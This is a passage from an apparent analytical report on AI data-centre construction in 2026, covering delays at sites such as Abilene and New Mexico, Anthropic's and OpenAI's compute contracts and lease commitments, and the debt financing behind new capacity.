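Including cooling and other overheads, 824 MW of IT load corresponds to the 1.2 GW usually quoted for the site.

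The first building took 16 months and the whole campus took about 29, if the last row is right. The site's existing 200 MW substation, built in 2022 and expanded in 2024, helps to explain the fast start. Epoch AI thinks it was enough for the first two buildings. Texas approved Crusoe's 360 MW gas plant six days after the company applied. Crusoe ordered the first ten turbines in December 2024 and finished the plant in January 2026, according to Cleanview. The first two buildings were running by then, so Abilene's early speed is weak evidence for the benefits of on-site gas.

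Several of the dates are disputed. Crusoe announced in September 2025 that both buildings in the first phase were live, but a satellite image from that week showed trucks and construction equipment still at the second. Building permits gave March 2026 for Buildings 3 and 4. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI first counted them as running from 1 April, then moved the date to late May after Oracle wrote on 22 April that 200 MW was operational. Even late May may be too early, because Cleanview, citing a Crusoe press release, reported in June that Buildings 3 and 4 were still not online.

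The November date is the least certain. Epoch AI noticed that Building 8 looked about as finished in March as Building 3 had the previous September. It assumed that Building 3 had opened seven months later, in April, so it added seven months to March. But its timeline now has Building 3 opening in late May, eight months after the September image. By the same reasoning, Building 8 would open in late November, or in December if Cleanview is right about the earlier buildings.

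Power and cooling faults took Abilene offline for days at a time during its first winter of operation, according to reporting by The Information that Cleanview cites. In March 2026 OpenAI dropped a planned expansion there, and Microsoft later took the space.

Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which runs on grid power, began construction at about the same time as Abilene. It had 500 MW by June 2025 and passed 1 GW in March 2026. Cleanview calls this five times Abilene's capacity at the time, but seems to compare New Carlisle's total power with Abilene's IT load. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene's 200 MW of IT load needed about 300 MW in total, which makes New Carlisle more than three times as large. The first gigawatt-scale campus therefore ran on the grid, but few places could have offered Amazon a gigawatt so soon, so this doesn't show that grid power is generally faster.

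### Oracle's New Mexico campus

Project Jupiter, at Santa Teresa near the Mexican border, is to have four buildings and 2.45 GW of on-site generation. Its public schedule had construction starting in late 2025 and operations a year later.

The first plan was for two gas-turbine plants, each with its own air permit. The applicant asked for limits of 248.9 and 249.97 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, so each plant would stay just below the 250-ton threshold. In December 2025 state regulators wrote that the plants could emit as much as 521 and 388 tons. In March 2026 the regulators postponed their decision from April to July and ordered a public hearing, citing about 7,155 comments and the applicant's plans to change the design. In April the developers dropped the turbines and applied to use fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons.

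Fuel cells still need gas, and the site needs a new pipeline almost 18 miles long to supply it. The contract called for the pipeline to open by 15 August 2026. On 20 March New Mexico's State Land Office refused to let it cross state land. In April staff at FERC, the federal energy regulator, objected that the state's historic preservation office had not approved the route. The pipeline company did not resolve the objection within 30 days, and in May FERC began a full review, including a search for routes that avoid state land. The company replied that no workable alternative existed. In July the land commissioner refused again, citing environmental concerns and minimal revenue for the state, according to *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again* (D'Ammassa, 2026).

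Forecasts for the site now differ by about two years. In August the pipeline company moved its opening date to 1 February 2027. According to 杨, in *甲骨文一度跌5%，“星际之门”关键AI数据中心配套天然气管道延期*, Energy Aspects analyst Josh Garcia said that date might be unrealistic and expected the pipeline to open in the second half of 2027 at the earliest. Knuhtsen and colleagues had already moved their estimate of first power to 2029. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver capacity in the first half of 2027, and in August it maintained that the project was on track.

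Oracle's later actions fit a long delay better. Prior's *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Issues Force Majeure Warning* (2026) reports that by October Oracle had sent the developer a force majeure notice, a formal warning that events outside a party's control may affect a contract. Oracle was also considering bringing in gas by truck, as it has done for more than a year at a data centre near Salt Lake City. Trucked gas costs about four times as much as pipeline gas, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026), but volume is a larger problem than price. The pipeline would carry up to 400 million cubic feet a day, and a trailer of compressed gas holds very roughly 400,000. Trucks might bring enough to start part of one building, but matching the pipeline's full capacity would take about a thousand deliveries a day.

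Even if the pipeline opened on its new date, it would probably have no fuel cells to supply. Construction of the fuel-cell plant had not begun in mid-October, Gentin (2026) reported in *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues*. The developers were still waiting for the air permit and had just proposed another design change. *Project Jupiter Microgrid Cuts Permitted Emissions by 35%*, an Oracle press release on WebWire, presents the change as a response to regulators and the public. In November the developers joined the state in asking to postpone the permit hearing, their own first request for a delay, Gentin reported in *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter*.

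### How much arrived in 2026

In February the research firm Sightline Climate counted 140 data centre projects worldwide, totalling at least 16 GW, that developers planned to open in 2026. It expected 30% to 50% of them to be late. Only 5 GW was under construction, and a quarter of the projects had not disclosed a source of power. Sightline had tallied just nine cancellations. In the spring, many news outlets overstated this estimate, reporting that half of the US data centres planned for 2026 would be delayed or cancelled.

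Bloomberg used Sightline's data in an April story about American dependence on Chinese electrical parts. According to Futurism, the figure this time was 12 GW for the United States alone, with a third under construction. Other outlets turned a forecast made mostly of delays into a report of widespread cancellations. The headline of TechRadar's *If one piece of your supply chain is delayed* describes nearly half of US projects as "canceled or delayed", although the article itself says a third to a half are likely to be.

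Knuhtsen and colleagues reject even the original figures. They find more than 5 GW under construction at the two largest hyperscalers alone, and argue that most of the projects reported as late were never credible prospects for 2026. Over six months, their forecast of North American capacity at the end of the year changed by about 1% for sites that hyperscalers build themselves and less than 5% for colocation.

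But a stable forecast doesn't show that projects met their developers' dates. If a developer promises 2026 and SemiAnalysis has always expected 2028, Sightline would count a project that opens in 2028 as two years late, even though SemiAnalysis's forecast never changed. So Sightline could be right that many developers would miss their dates while SemiAnalysis is right that the year's total would hardly change. A second firm, Currence, also thought perhaps half of the year's projects would be late, according to *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance* (Denning, 2026). SemiAnalysis sells its forecast to investors, so it has an interest in discrediting rivals, though its customers would notice if its forecast were off by half.

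Chip sales support the objection that Sightline's count is too low. If sales kept growing 2.5 times a year and installation took one or two quarters, about 20 million to 26 million H100e would have entered service during 2026. At Abilene's rate of about 810 watts of IT load per H100e, these chips would need 16 to 21 GW worldwide. Sightline's figures imply that only 8 to 11 GW would open on time, including power for cooling. This comparison is rough because some new chips replace old ones in existing buildings, others go to sites below Sightline's 50 MW threshold, and the sales figure is an extrapolation. Still, a shortfall that large would have left a large number of chips idle, which is hard to reconcile with a rental market that was sold out in the spring.

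The amount of capacity delayed depends on whose schedule is used. By the developers' dates, up to 2.45 GW was behind schedule at the New Mexico campus alone. Some late projects from 2025 also added to the 2026 total, since Sightline found that 26% of the 110 projects due in 2025 had been delayed. By October, SemiAnalysis counted 60 GW under construction, mostly relevant to 2027 and later. In *Datacenters 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) conceded that builders everywhere faced late suppliers and absent workers.

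Local opposition seems to have blocked little of the capacity planned for 2026. At least 12 states had moratorium bills by April, but the four Indiana counties that SemiAnalysis names as having enacted bans had no data centres. Maine's governor vetoed what would have been the first statewide ban, and the state had less than 5 MW planned. The effect on later years could be larger. Data Center Watch counted some 75 projects, worth an estimated $130 billion, blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. A data centre can take four years from land purchase to delivery, so many of these would not have opened before 2028 anyway. Developers often move a rejected project elsewhere, so the number blocked overstates the eventual loss.

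### Why the labs wanted 20 to 30 megawatts

OpenAI and Anthropic had signed contracts for many gigawatts, but in September 2026 they were also looking for sites of 20 to 30 MW. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI pursue smaller AI data center deals* (Santos, 2026), both had explored deals in the Nordic countries, and Anthropic had also explored deals in Britain. Both had discussed similar sites in the United States.

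The main attraction of renting spare capacity in an existing data centre is speed. The site may have a few megawatts free, which a tenant can use long before a new campus gets its grid connection. Jabez Tan, head of research at Structure Research, told reporters that this can be more practical than waiting for one large block of capacity. Crusoe is also investing in smaller facilities, which it hopes to build faster and more cheaply.

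Small sites suit inference because different sites can handle separate requests, whereas a large training run needs its chips close together. Josh Rudin, a data-centre lawyer quoted by Bisnow, has seen a spike in demand for sites of 20 to 90 MW, with some large customers wanting to be nearer city centres. Network delays are short, so available power probably matters more than distance.

At Abilene's ratio of power to computing, a site with 25 MW of IT load would hold about 31,000 H100e, or about 170 GB200 racks. A lab would need 33 such sites to match Abilene, each with its own landlord, network links and maintenance staff. A few of these sites could relieve a shortage of inference capacity for some months, but they could not replace a delayed gigawatt campus, especially for training.

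## What gigawatt leases and compute contracts commit each side to

By November 2026 Anthropic had signed purchase and lease agreements worth $900.9 billion, most of them for compute. It must pay most of that money even if it loses customers. But almost a quarter of the total is either conditional, for example on a supplier securing financing, or under contracts that already allow termination. OpenAI forecasts spending even more than $900.9 billion through 2030, but its forecast is not binding.

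### Leases, cloud contracts and looser agreements

A colocation lease covers a building with power and cooling but no chips. A build-to-suit lease is similar, except that the tenant signs before construction and the landlord designs the building for that tenant. In a cloud contract, the provider also supplies the chips and keeps them running. A chip lease covers only the hardware, which the tenant can put in a building it rents from someone else.

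The table gives typical terms. Individual contracts vary a lot.

| Agreement | Who owns the chips | When payment starts | Usual length | Can the buyer cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colocation or build-to-suit lease | The tenant, or a company that leases chips to it | When the landlord hands over the space | 10 to 20 years | Rarely |
| Cloud contract | The cloud company | When capacity is ready, or on a date in the contract | A few months to 10 years | Usually not, though some allow 90 days' notice |
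| Chip purchase | The buyer | Sometimes a deposit, with the rest around delivery | One-off | Usually not without a penalty |
| Chip lease | The leasing company | On delivery of the chips | About 5 years | Only if the other side defaults |
| Option | Nobody yet | When the holder uses it, apart from any fee | Until it expires | The holder can let it lapse |
| Letter of intent | Nobody yet | Only after a final contract | Until the parties sign or give up | Usually |

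Anthropic's take-or-pay contract with Google commits it to pay at least $111.1 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, or about $15 billion a year on average, according to a draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," Anthropic wrote, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. If the minimum were a flat $15 billion a year and Anthropic used only $10 billion of computing in 2028, it would still owe Google the other $5 billion.

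Amazon has similar terms for $110 billion through April 2036. Anthropic can leave its $31.4 billion Microsoft contract only if Microsoft seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the problem.

When a lab commits to a minimum in dollars, the amount of computing it gets depends on the price. If the price halves and the provider passes that on, the same $15 billion buys twice as much. A chip lease doesn't let the lab benefit from falling prices in this way, because it keeps paying the agreed rent for chips that may be out of date. Anthropic's biggest commitment in the draft was of this kind: $161.2 billion of equipment leases connected with Broadcom, which neither side can cancel unless the other defaults.

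Forlini gives a lower figure, $125.2 billion of rent over five years, excluding interest. Both figures could describe the same leases if the higher one includes interest. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Broadcom has agreed to accept notes in place of up to $42 billion of rent, at a normal rate of 9%. At that rate, repaying $125.2 billion in five equal annual instalments would cost about $161 billion. The match with the higher figure could be a coincidence, since the real payments probably start low and rise as chips arrive.

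Options and letters of intent make announcements look bigger than the commitments behind them. A tenant that leases 200 MW with an option on another 300 MW can announce a 500 MW deal while owing rent on only 200 MW. In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent for at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems, under which Nvidia planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. Two months later Nvidia warned its shareholders that the companies might never reach a final agreement.

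Talks commit companies to even less. DCD's *Anthropic and Nscale in talks for second $45bn deal* covers an agreement that would double Anthropic's business with the neocloud Nscale, but neither company owes the other anything under it until they sign.

### What the provider has to deliver

Labs normally start paying when the capacity is ready, so if a building is late, the landlord loses rent, and the lab loses customers. The contract usually sets a limit on the delay. It may also excuse a provider that can't raise the money or find a site.

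Anthropic's contracts with neoclouds have several such conditions. Nscale must use its "best efforts" to obtain financing, which means it has to try but need not succeed. Parekh reports that Anthropic can leave that $45 billion contract under a condition tied to a site in West Virginia. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic's $34.9 billion commitment to the neocloud Lambda ends if Lambda doesn't secure the lease on its building. AMD has agreed to supply capacity that Anthropic expects to be worth over $20 billion, subject to terms on price, financing and capacity.

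These conditions release Lambda from delivering and Anthropic from paying if Lambda never gets the building. A signed contract can therefore end with no computing and no payment, which matters to anyone using contracts to predict supply. In November, Anthropic added a warning to its prospectus that suppliers who depend on outside financing might deliver late, deliver less or raise their prices.

Parekh writes that former bitcoin miners building for Anthropic have already renegotiated leases and pushed back delivery dates. One of them, Cipher, agreed to absorb the first $359 million of cost overruns at a Texas site it is building for Fluidstack, which develops and operates data centres for Anthropic.

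Power agreements put more of the risk on the lab. Some of Anthropic's power and data-centre agreements run for 20 years, with rent that rises annually and no cap on the fuel costs Anthropic pays, so it bears any increase in gas prices (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Anthropic has also guaranteed up to $500 million of a colocation provider's power contract.

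### Counting the same gigawatt more than once

A gigawatt often passes through several companies before a lab uses it, and each company may announce it, so adding up the announcements can inflate a total. Prices from 22V Research (2026) give an idea of how much. A powered building without chips rents for about $2 million per megawatt a year, while Anthropic's contracts with Nscale and Lambda, which include Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, cost about $16 million per megawatt a year. That price is consistent with the Nscale contract terms in Kobie (2026), in *Reports*, of $45 billion for 460 MW over six years, or $16.3 million per megawatt a year.

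Suppose a developer leases a 1 GW building to a neocloud for 20 years, and the neocloud fills it with chips and rents it to a lab for six years.

| Announcement | Capacity | Contract value |
|---|---|---|
| Developer: lease to the neocloud | 1 GW | $40 billion |
| Neocloud: cloud contract with the lab | 1 GW | $96 billion |
| Lab: new computing capacity | 1 GW | $96 billion |
| Sum of the announcements | 3 GW | $232 billion |
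| What the lab actually gets and pays | 1 GW | $96 billion |

The neocloud's chip order could be counted as yet another gigawatt, since Nvidia also describes some of its sales in gigawatts. The neocloud pays for the chips and the first six years of the building lease out of the lab's $96 billion, so adding those payments to the $96 billion counts the same money twice. But the lab has promised nothing for the last 14 years of the lease, and the neocloud will need another customer for them.

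At Abilene, Crusoe as builder, Oracle as operator and OpenAI as user can each truthfully claim the same 1.2 GW project. The Texas site that Cipher is building for Fluidstack, which serves Anthropic, has the same structure.

Adding up the suppliers' official filings doesn't give a reliable total, because they describe overlapping parts of some deals and omit others. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* used the filings of four companies to trace a fifth, which buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Anthropic's contract with CoreWeave, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, appears in a CoreWeave press release but in none of CoreWeave's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

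It is safer to count gigawatts at the building and dollars at the final user. If Anthropic leases a 1 GW building from one company and 1 GW of TPUs to run in it from another, both payments belong in the dollar total, but the capacity is still only one gigawatt.

### The leasing market

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that companies signed $1.3 trillion of data-centre leases between January and mid-October 2026. They describe slightly under $1 trillion of that total as binding or non-cancellable. The rest presumably includes leases that depend on a condition or that the tenant can cancel.

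How much capacity the $1.3 trillion pays for depends on whether the rent covers chips as well as the building. At $2 million per megawatt a year, an empty building costs $30 billion per gigawatt over a 15-year lease and $40 billion over 20 years, so $1.3 trillion would pay for 33 to 43 GW. If all the contracts included chips at Nscale's price, it would pay for only about 13 GW. The higher range is more plausible for a count of data-centre leases, and it is compatible with the 60 GW that SemiAnalysis counted as under construction in October, some of which hyperscalers were building for themselves.

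Many tenants sign leases long before the buildings are ready. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic had about $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't started, up from $50.2 billion six months earlier. These leases begin between 2026 and 2028. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year, so almost all its capacity belongs to other companies. Those companies use Anthropic's promise to pay rent to help finance construction.

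### Why Anthropic's totals range from $517 billion to $900.9 billion

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, on 26 October and has amended it several times. News reports before and after that date gave very different totals for Anthropic's commitments.

| Total | Date (2026) | What it covers | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $517 billion | 6 September | Deals made since October 2025, for at least 14.8 GW | Reporters' tally |
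| $518 billion | 29 September | Contracts with six partners | Draft prospectus |
| Up to $750 billion | 20 October | Cloud contracts, Broadcom leases and deals still under negotiation | Calculated from a later draft |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | 26 October | $417 billion of agreements, plus an estimate for more TPUs | Calculated from the prospectus |
| $895.4 billion | 2 November | Purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after September | Disclosed |
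| $900.9 billion | 10 November | Purchase and lease obligations, updated | Disclosed |

The two lowest totals are almost equal by coincidence. The first comes from The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. Parekh lists the main deals in that total: more than $300 billion with Amazon and Google, $80 billion with Nscale and Lambda, $50 billion with Fluidstack, up to $45 billion with SpaceX and at least $30 billion with Microsoft. These add up to about $505 billion. The remaining $12 billion or so is too little to cover Broadcom's $161.2 billion, unless some of it is counted in Google's share.

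The draft prospectus leaves out Nscale, Lambda and Fluidstack. Its $518 billion total consists of $161.2 billion for Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, up to $84.5 billion for SpaceX's AI business xAI, $31.4 billion for Microsoft and about $20 billion for AMD. Anthropic told investors that about 80% was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft make up that share, so the other 20% must be xAI and AMD.

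Forlini's range consists of $417 billion of agreements and an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031. She dates the $417 billion to the end of 2025, which can't be right. According to Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic then had $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and $50.2 billion of leases that hadn't started, or about $105 billion at most.

The $750 billion figure combines about $450 billion of cloud contracts, more than $160 billion of Broadcom leases and up to $150 billion of unsigned deals, which are probably for the same TPUs. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the cloud contracts at $475 billion or more.

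The official total first appeared in the 2 November amendment (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The known changes explain about a third of the gap between the total in the September draft and the latest one.

| Step | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Six partners in the September draft | 518 |
| Nscale and Lambda | about 85 |
| Increase in the SpaceX contracts, to $120.5 billion | 36 |
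| Increase in Google's contract, to $121.3 billion | 10 |
| Everything else | about 252 |
| Total on 10 November | 901 |

This calculation assumes that the final total includes the SpaceX contracts in full. "Everything else" is probably mostly long leases on buildings and power. At $2 million per megawatt a year, $252 billion would pay for 20 years' rent on about 6 GW of empty buildings, which is plausible for a company planning to use more than 15 GW by 2028. Some of the extra TPUs that were previously only estimated may also now be under signed contract.

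### What $35 billion per gigawatt means

The contracts average about $35 billion per gigawatt over their life ($517 billion for 14.8 GW). This average is a poor guide to the price of computing because the contracts differ so much. Amazon and Google account for 11 GW and a little over $300 billion across roughly ten years, or about $2.7 billion per gigawatt a year. Nscale charges $16.3 billion per gigawatt a year, six times as much.

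Amazon's and Google's own chips are cheaper than Nvidia's, but surely not by that much. More likely, the dollar figures are minimums while the gigawatts are maximums. A lab can promise to spend at least $110 billion and have access to far more capacity than that would buy. If Anthropic used all 11 GW, it would probably pay much more than $300 billion.

The average also mixes contracts that include chips with leases for buildings alone. For example, Anthropic's 20-year lease with the former bitcoin miner TeraWulf covers 401 MW in Kentucky, and TeraWulf delivers the space across 2027 and 2028. Leasing a building without chips for 20 years costs about $40 billion per gigawatt at 22V Research's price. That is close to the $35 billion average, but the tenant still has to pay for chips.

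### SpaceX and the 90-day exit

Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either party could leave on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's first description of the contracts, which the software developer Willison (2026) quoted in May. Cape Fear Advisors calculated in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* that these terms committed Anthropic to only about $3.8 billion, the cost of the first 90 days, although news reports valued the deal at up to $45 billion. By the same method, Google was committed to about $5.5 billion under its own contract with SpaceX.

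SpaceX's final prospectus in June added that neither side could give notice for the first three months. Anthropic and SpaceX then enlarged the deal several times.

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly price at full delivery | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Maximum total | About $44 billion to $46 billion | $120.5 billion |
| First notice possible | About August 2026 | January and March 2027, for two contracts |
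| Earliest exit | Early November 2026 | Early April and late May 2027 |

The dates come from *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). SpaceX should reach full delivery in December, and Anthropic could leave both contracts by the end of May. Even if Anthropic paid the full $3.1 billion every month from October until then, it would spend about $25 billion. Its firm commitment from October onwards is therefore at most about a fifth of the headline total.

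The exit clause suits SpaceX at least as well as Anthropic. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote in May that SpaceX had asked for the short term and might want the computing capacity back if supplies got very tight. SpaceX also relied on the clause when SEC staff asked why it hadn't published the contracts. It replied that its business didn't substantially depend on them, partly because either party could leave and partly because other customers would take the chips.

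Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, about half of its $9.9 billion compute bill, and wrote that this cost "significantly more" than comparable computing under long contracts. This spending and $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations turned a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter into a $567 million loss in the third. Anthropic doesn't name the supplier, but SpaceX earned $5.03 billion that quarter from a customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic.

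Anthropic intends to replace short-term compute with cheaper capacity as its own long-term sites open. The risk is that SpaceX could also give notice in early 2027, before many of those sites are ready. Anthropic reportedly returned some chips in November 2026. If the chips were SpaceX's, SpaceX must have agreed to change the contracts, because Anthropic couldn't yet give notice under them.

### How much Anthropic can avoid paying

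Anthropic's November amendment classifies about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion as conditional or terminable. Cape Fear Advisors notes that only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026. Anthropic would pay SpaceX that much in about six weeks at the full rate, so the $213.8 billion can't include all of SpaceX's contracts. The $895.4 billion total must either include them as firm commitments or exclude the months that Anthropic could cancel.

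If the total counts the SpaceX payments as firm, Anthropic could avoid about $95 billion more by leaving that contract at the earliest date. The conditional or avoidable amount would then be nearer $310 billion, or a third of all its commitments. Anthropic would still have to pay almost $600 billion if its suppliers deliver.

The payments are spread unevenly over nearly two decades, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

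| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $449 billion | $30 billion |

The first year's payments are slightly more than four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion. The yearly average for the next period is about 70% higher. Anthropic could easily cover these payments if its revenue kept growing at close to its 2026 pace, but not if revenue stayed flat. The later payments are smaller mainly because most chip and cloud contracts will have ended, leaving leases on buildings and power. Anthropic will need new chips for those buildings, so its actual spending in the 2030s should be much higher than $30 billion a year if it is still growing.

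Anthropic's customers had committed to far less at the end of June, about $10.8 billion of future purchases, and many of them can use less or leave with little notice. Kahn reports that Anthropic is offering businesses lower token prices if they sign multi-year contracts with fixed minimums, much like the ones it has signed with its suppliers.

### Anthropic Direct: the building first, the chips later

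Anthropic Direct is the company's programme for leasing chips itself and putting them in dedicated data centres. Partners find the land and power and operate the sites. The first site opened in 2026.

Anthropic began the programme partly because the cloud companies wouldn't sell it as much capacity as it wanted. It also considers Amazon, Google and Microsoft competitors, and the draft prospectus warns that they might keep scarce computing capacity for their own products. The draft also lists the short operating histories of some new partners as a risk.

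The programme lets Anthropic secure a site before deciding how many chips to put in it. Anthropic normally orders computing capacity 12 to 18 months before using it, while a site with a new grid connection can take several years. Reserving an empty 1 GW building costs about $2 billion a year at 22V Research's price, compared with $16 billion for the building and chips together. If demand is weak when the building opens, Anthropic can delay the chips and save most of the cost.

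The building lease is still a large commitment, at about $40 billion per gigawatt over 20 years. That is more than 40% of the cost of a six-year cloud contract that includes chips. The Broadcom chip leases last five years, so one building lease spans four generations of leased hardware. If new racks require a redesign, as they did at Core Scientific's Denton campus, Anthropic might have to pay to alter a building it can't leave.

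Direct leasing would make Anthropic much more dependent on one kind of chip. 22V Research estimates that custom accelerators from Broadcom, such as the TPU, will make up more than 70% of Anthropic's capacity by the end of the decade, and that Nvidia's share will peak in 2027.

### OpenAI's forecast and what has changed

OpenAI expects to spend about $750 billion on compute through 2030, up from a forecast of $665 billion earlier in 2026, according to Parekh. In April it told investors it planned to have 30 GW by 2030. The closest figure for Anthropic is the $451.6 billion due before the end of 2030, but that covers only contracts it has already signed, while OpenAI's figure covers all its expected compute spending. The gap between their plans is therefore probably smaller than the difference between these figures.

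The comparison is fairer when it accounts for planned capacity. Parekh puts Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW in 2025, 5 GW in 2026, 9.5 GW in 2027 and over 15 GW in 2028. The table assumes that these are year-end figures, that Anthropic then stays at 15 GW, and that OpenAI grows at a steady rate from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. A gigawatt-year is one gigawatt in use for one year.

| | OpenAI, 2026 to 2030 | Anthropic, October 2026 to 2030 |
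|---|---|---|
| Spending | $750 billion (forecast) | $451.6 billion (signed commitments) |
| Capacity used | About 51 gigawatt-years | About 51 gigawatt-years |
| Cost per gigawatt-year | About $15 billion | About $9 billion |

OpenAI's result is close to Nscale's price, so its spending forecast and its 30 GW target are at least compatible. If OpenAI instead added the same number of gigawatts each year, it would use more capacity early on and the cost would fall to about $9 billion. Anthropic's low figure may mean that it pays less for Google's and Amazon's chips, or that it hasn't yet signed for all the chips its buildings will need, as one would expect under Anthropic Direct.

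OpenAI's plans have changed considerably since November 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. The $750 billion forecast isn't clear evidence of a cut, because it leaves out about the last three of those years, when spending should be highest. The $1.4 trillion also seems to have included looser agreements, such as the Nvidia letter of intent.

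When OpenAI gave up its Abilene expansion, it lost the chance to grow there, but Microsoft took the space, so the capacity stayed in the market.

The computing capacity in New Mexico is behind schedule. If OpenAI's agreement with Oracle follows the usual pattern, OpenAI won't pay for the site until it is running. OpenAI's 2027 spending could then fall below forecast even if the company wants every gigawatt it has reserved.

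## Who finances the capacity and who bears the loss

Outside lenders are paying for most of the chips and buildings in Anthropic's first dedicated data centres. If Anthropic stopped paying rent, Broadcom and Google, which both profit from the project, would have to cover much of the loss. For years, hyperscalers paid for construction with their own cash, but by the autumn of 2026 three of the four biggest spenders were investing more than their businesses brought in. Lack of money delayed little construction in 2026, but further growth depends on how much more risk suppliers and lenders will accept.

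### How rent becomes a loan

A developer with a signed lease and no building can borrow against the future rent. It usually sets up a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a company that exists for one project and holds the building, the lease and the debt. The lenders have a claim on the rent, and on the building if the rent stops. If the rent repays the whole loan in equal annual payments, the most the SPV can borrow is:

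loan = annual rent × (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ) ÷ r

Here r is the interest rate and n is the number of years of rent.

TeraWulf's Lake Mariner campus, one of the sites for Anthropic, will have 378 MW of IT load. Fluidstack has leased it for ten years. At 22V Research's price of about $2 million per megawatt a year, the rent would be about $756 million a year. The project borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75% interest, and at that rate ten years of rent would be enough to repay about $5.1 billion. Lenders normally want a margin like this because the landlord also has running costs and the buildings may be finished late.

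At 5.75% interest, the same rent would repay $5.6 billion. A promise from a stronger company therefore lets a project borrow more, as well as saving interest.

### The debt behind Anthropic's first gigawatt

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a project that Anthropic announced in November 2025. About $34.5 billion of it is for chips. A special-purpose vehicle (SPV) called AI XPV Platform borrows the money, buys racks of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the lending, with Blackstone and several banks. According to Quartz (2026), other investors took about half of the debt, and the SPV also used some of its owners' money (equity).

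Lenders expect to release the SPV's funding in about 16 stages as racks arrive, with some $24 billion paid out by summer 2027. The debt therefore grows roughly in step with the hardware that secures it.

The lenders fall into three groups with different rights.

| Notes | Amount | Interest rate | Backed by Broadcom? | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes | Before B |
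| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | After A1 and A2 |

The buildings have separate loans. Five projects borrowed about $15.2 billion before construction. Fluidstack will rent the finished space and supply it to Anthropic, and Google has agreed to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. The last column shows Epoch AI's debt figures divided by IT load.

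| Site | Developer | IT load | Debt | Debt per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.20 billion | $8.5 billion |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.73 billion | $8.4 billion |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.30 billion | $7.7 billion |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 billion |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.70 billion | $13.3 billion |
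| Total | | 1,428 MW | $15.18 billion | $10.6 billion |

Developers borrowed about $8 billion per gigawatt for three of the sites and about $13 billion per gigawatt for the other two, River Bend and Meridian Arc. The average is $10.6 billion, but no site is close to it. River Bend and Meridian Arc may have cost more to build, or their developers may have borrowed a larger share of the cost.

### What a gigawatt costs

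The chip debt per gigawatt is less certain, because Broadcom (2026) describes the TPU systems only as "more than 1 gigawatt". If they total just over 1 GW, the debt is about $34.5 billion per gigawatt. If they fill all 1.43 GW of the buildings, it is $24 billion. Adding the debt on the buildings gives $35 billion to $45 billion per gigawatt, and the full cost must be higher because the owners also put in equity.

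Published costs range more widely. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion. Epoch AI's estimate of $32 billion for Abilene's 1.2 GW works out at $27 billion per gigawatt, and Gillett's figure of well over $40 billion works out at at least $33 billion. But the 1.2 GW includes power for cooling. Per gigawatt of IT load, of which Abilene has 824 MW, the same two estimates become $39 billion and at least $49 billion. Much of the apparent disagreement over cost therefore comes from whether the gigawatt includes cooling.

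Chips account for roughly 70% to 75% of the debt in Anthropic's project, and they wear out or go out of date much sooner than buildings. Google expects its servers and network equipment to last about six years and its data centres seven to 40 years. If AI demand collapsed, a lender with a claim on server racks would have to sell or rent them quickly, while one with a claim on a powered building could wait for a new tenant.

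### What Broadcom's promise is worth

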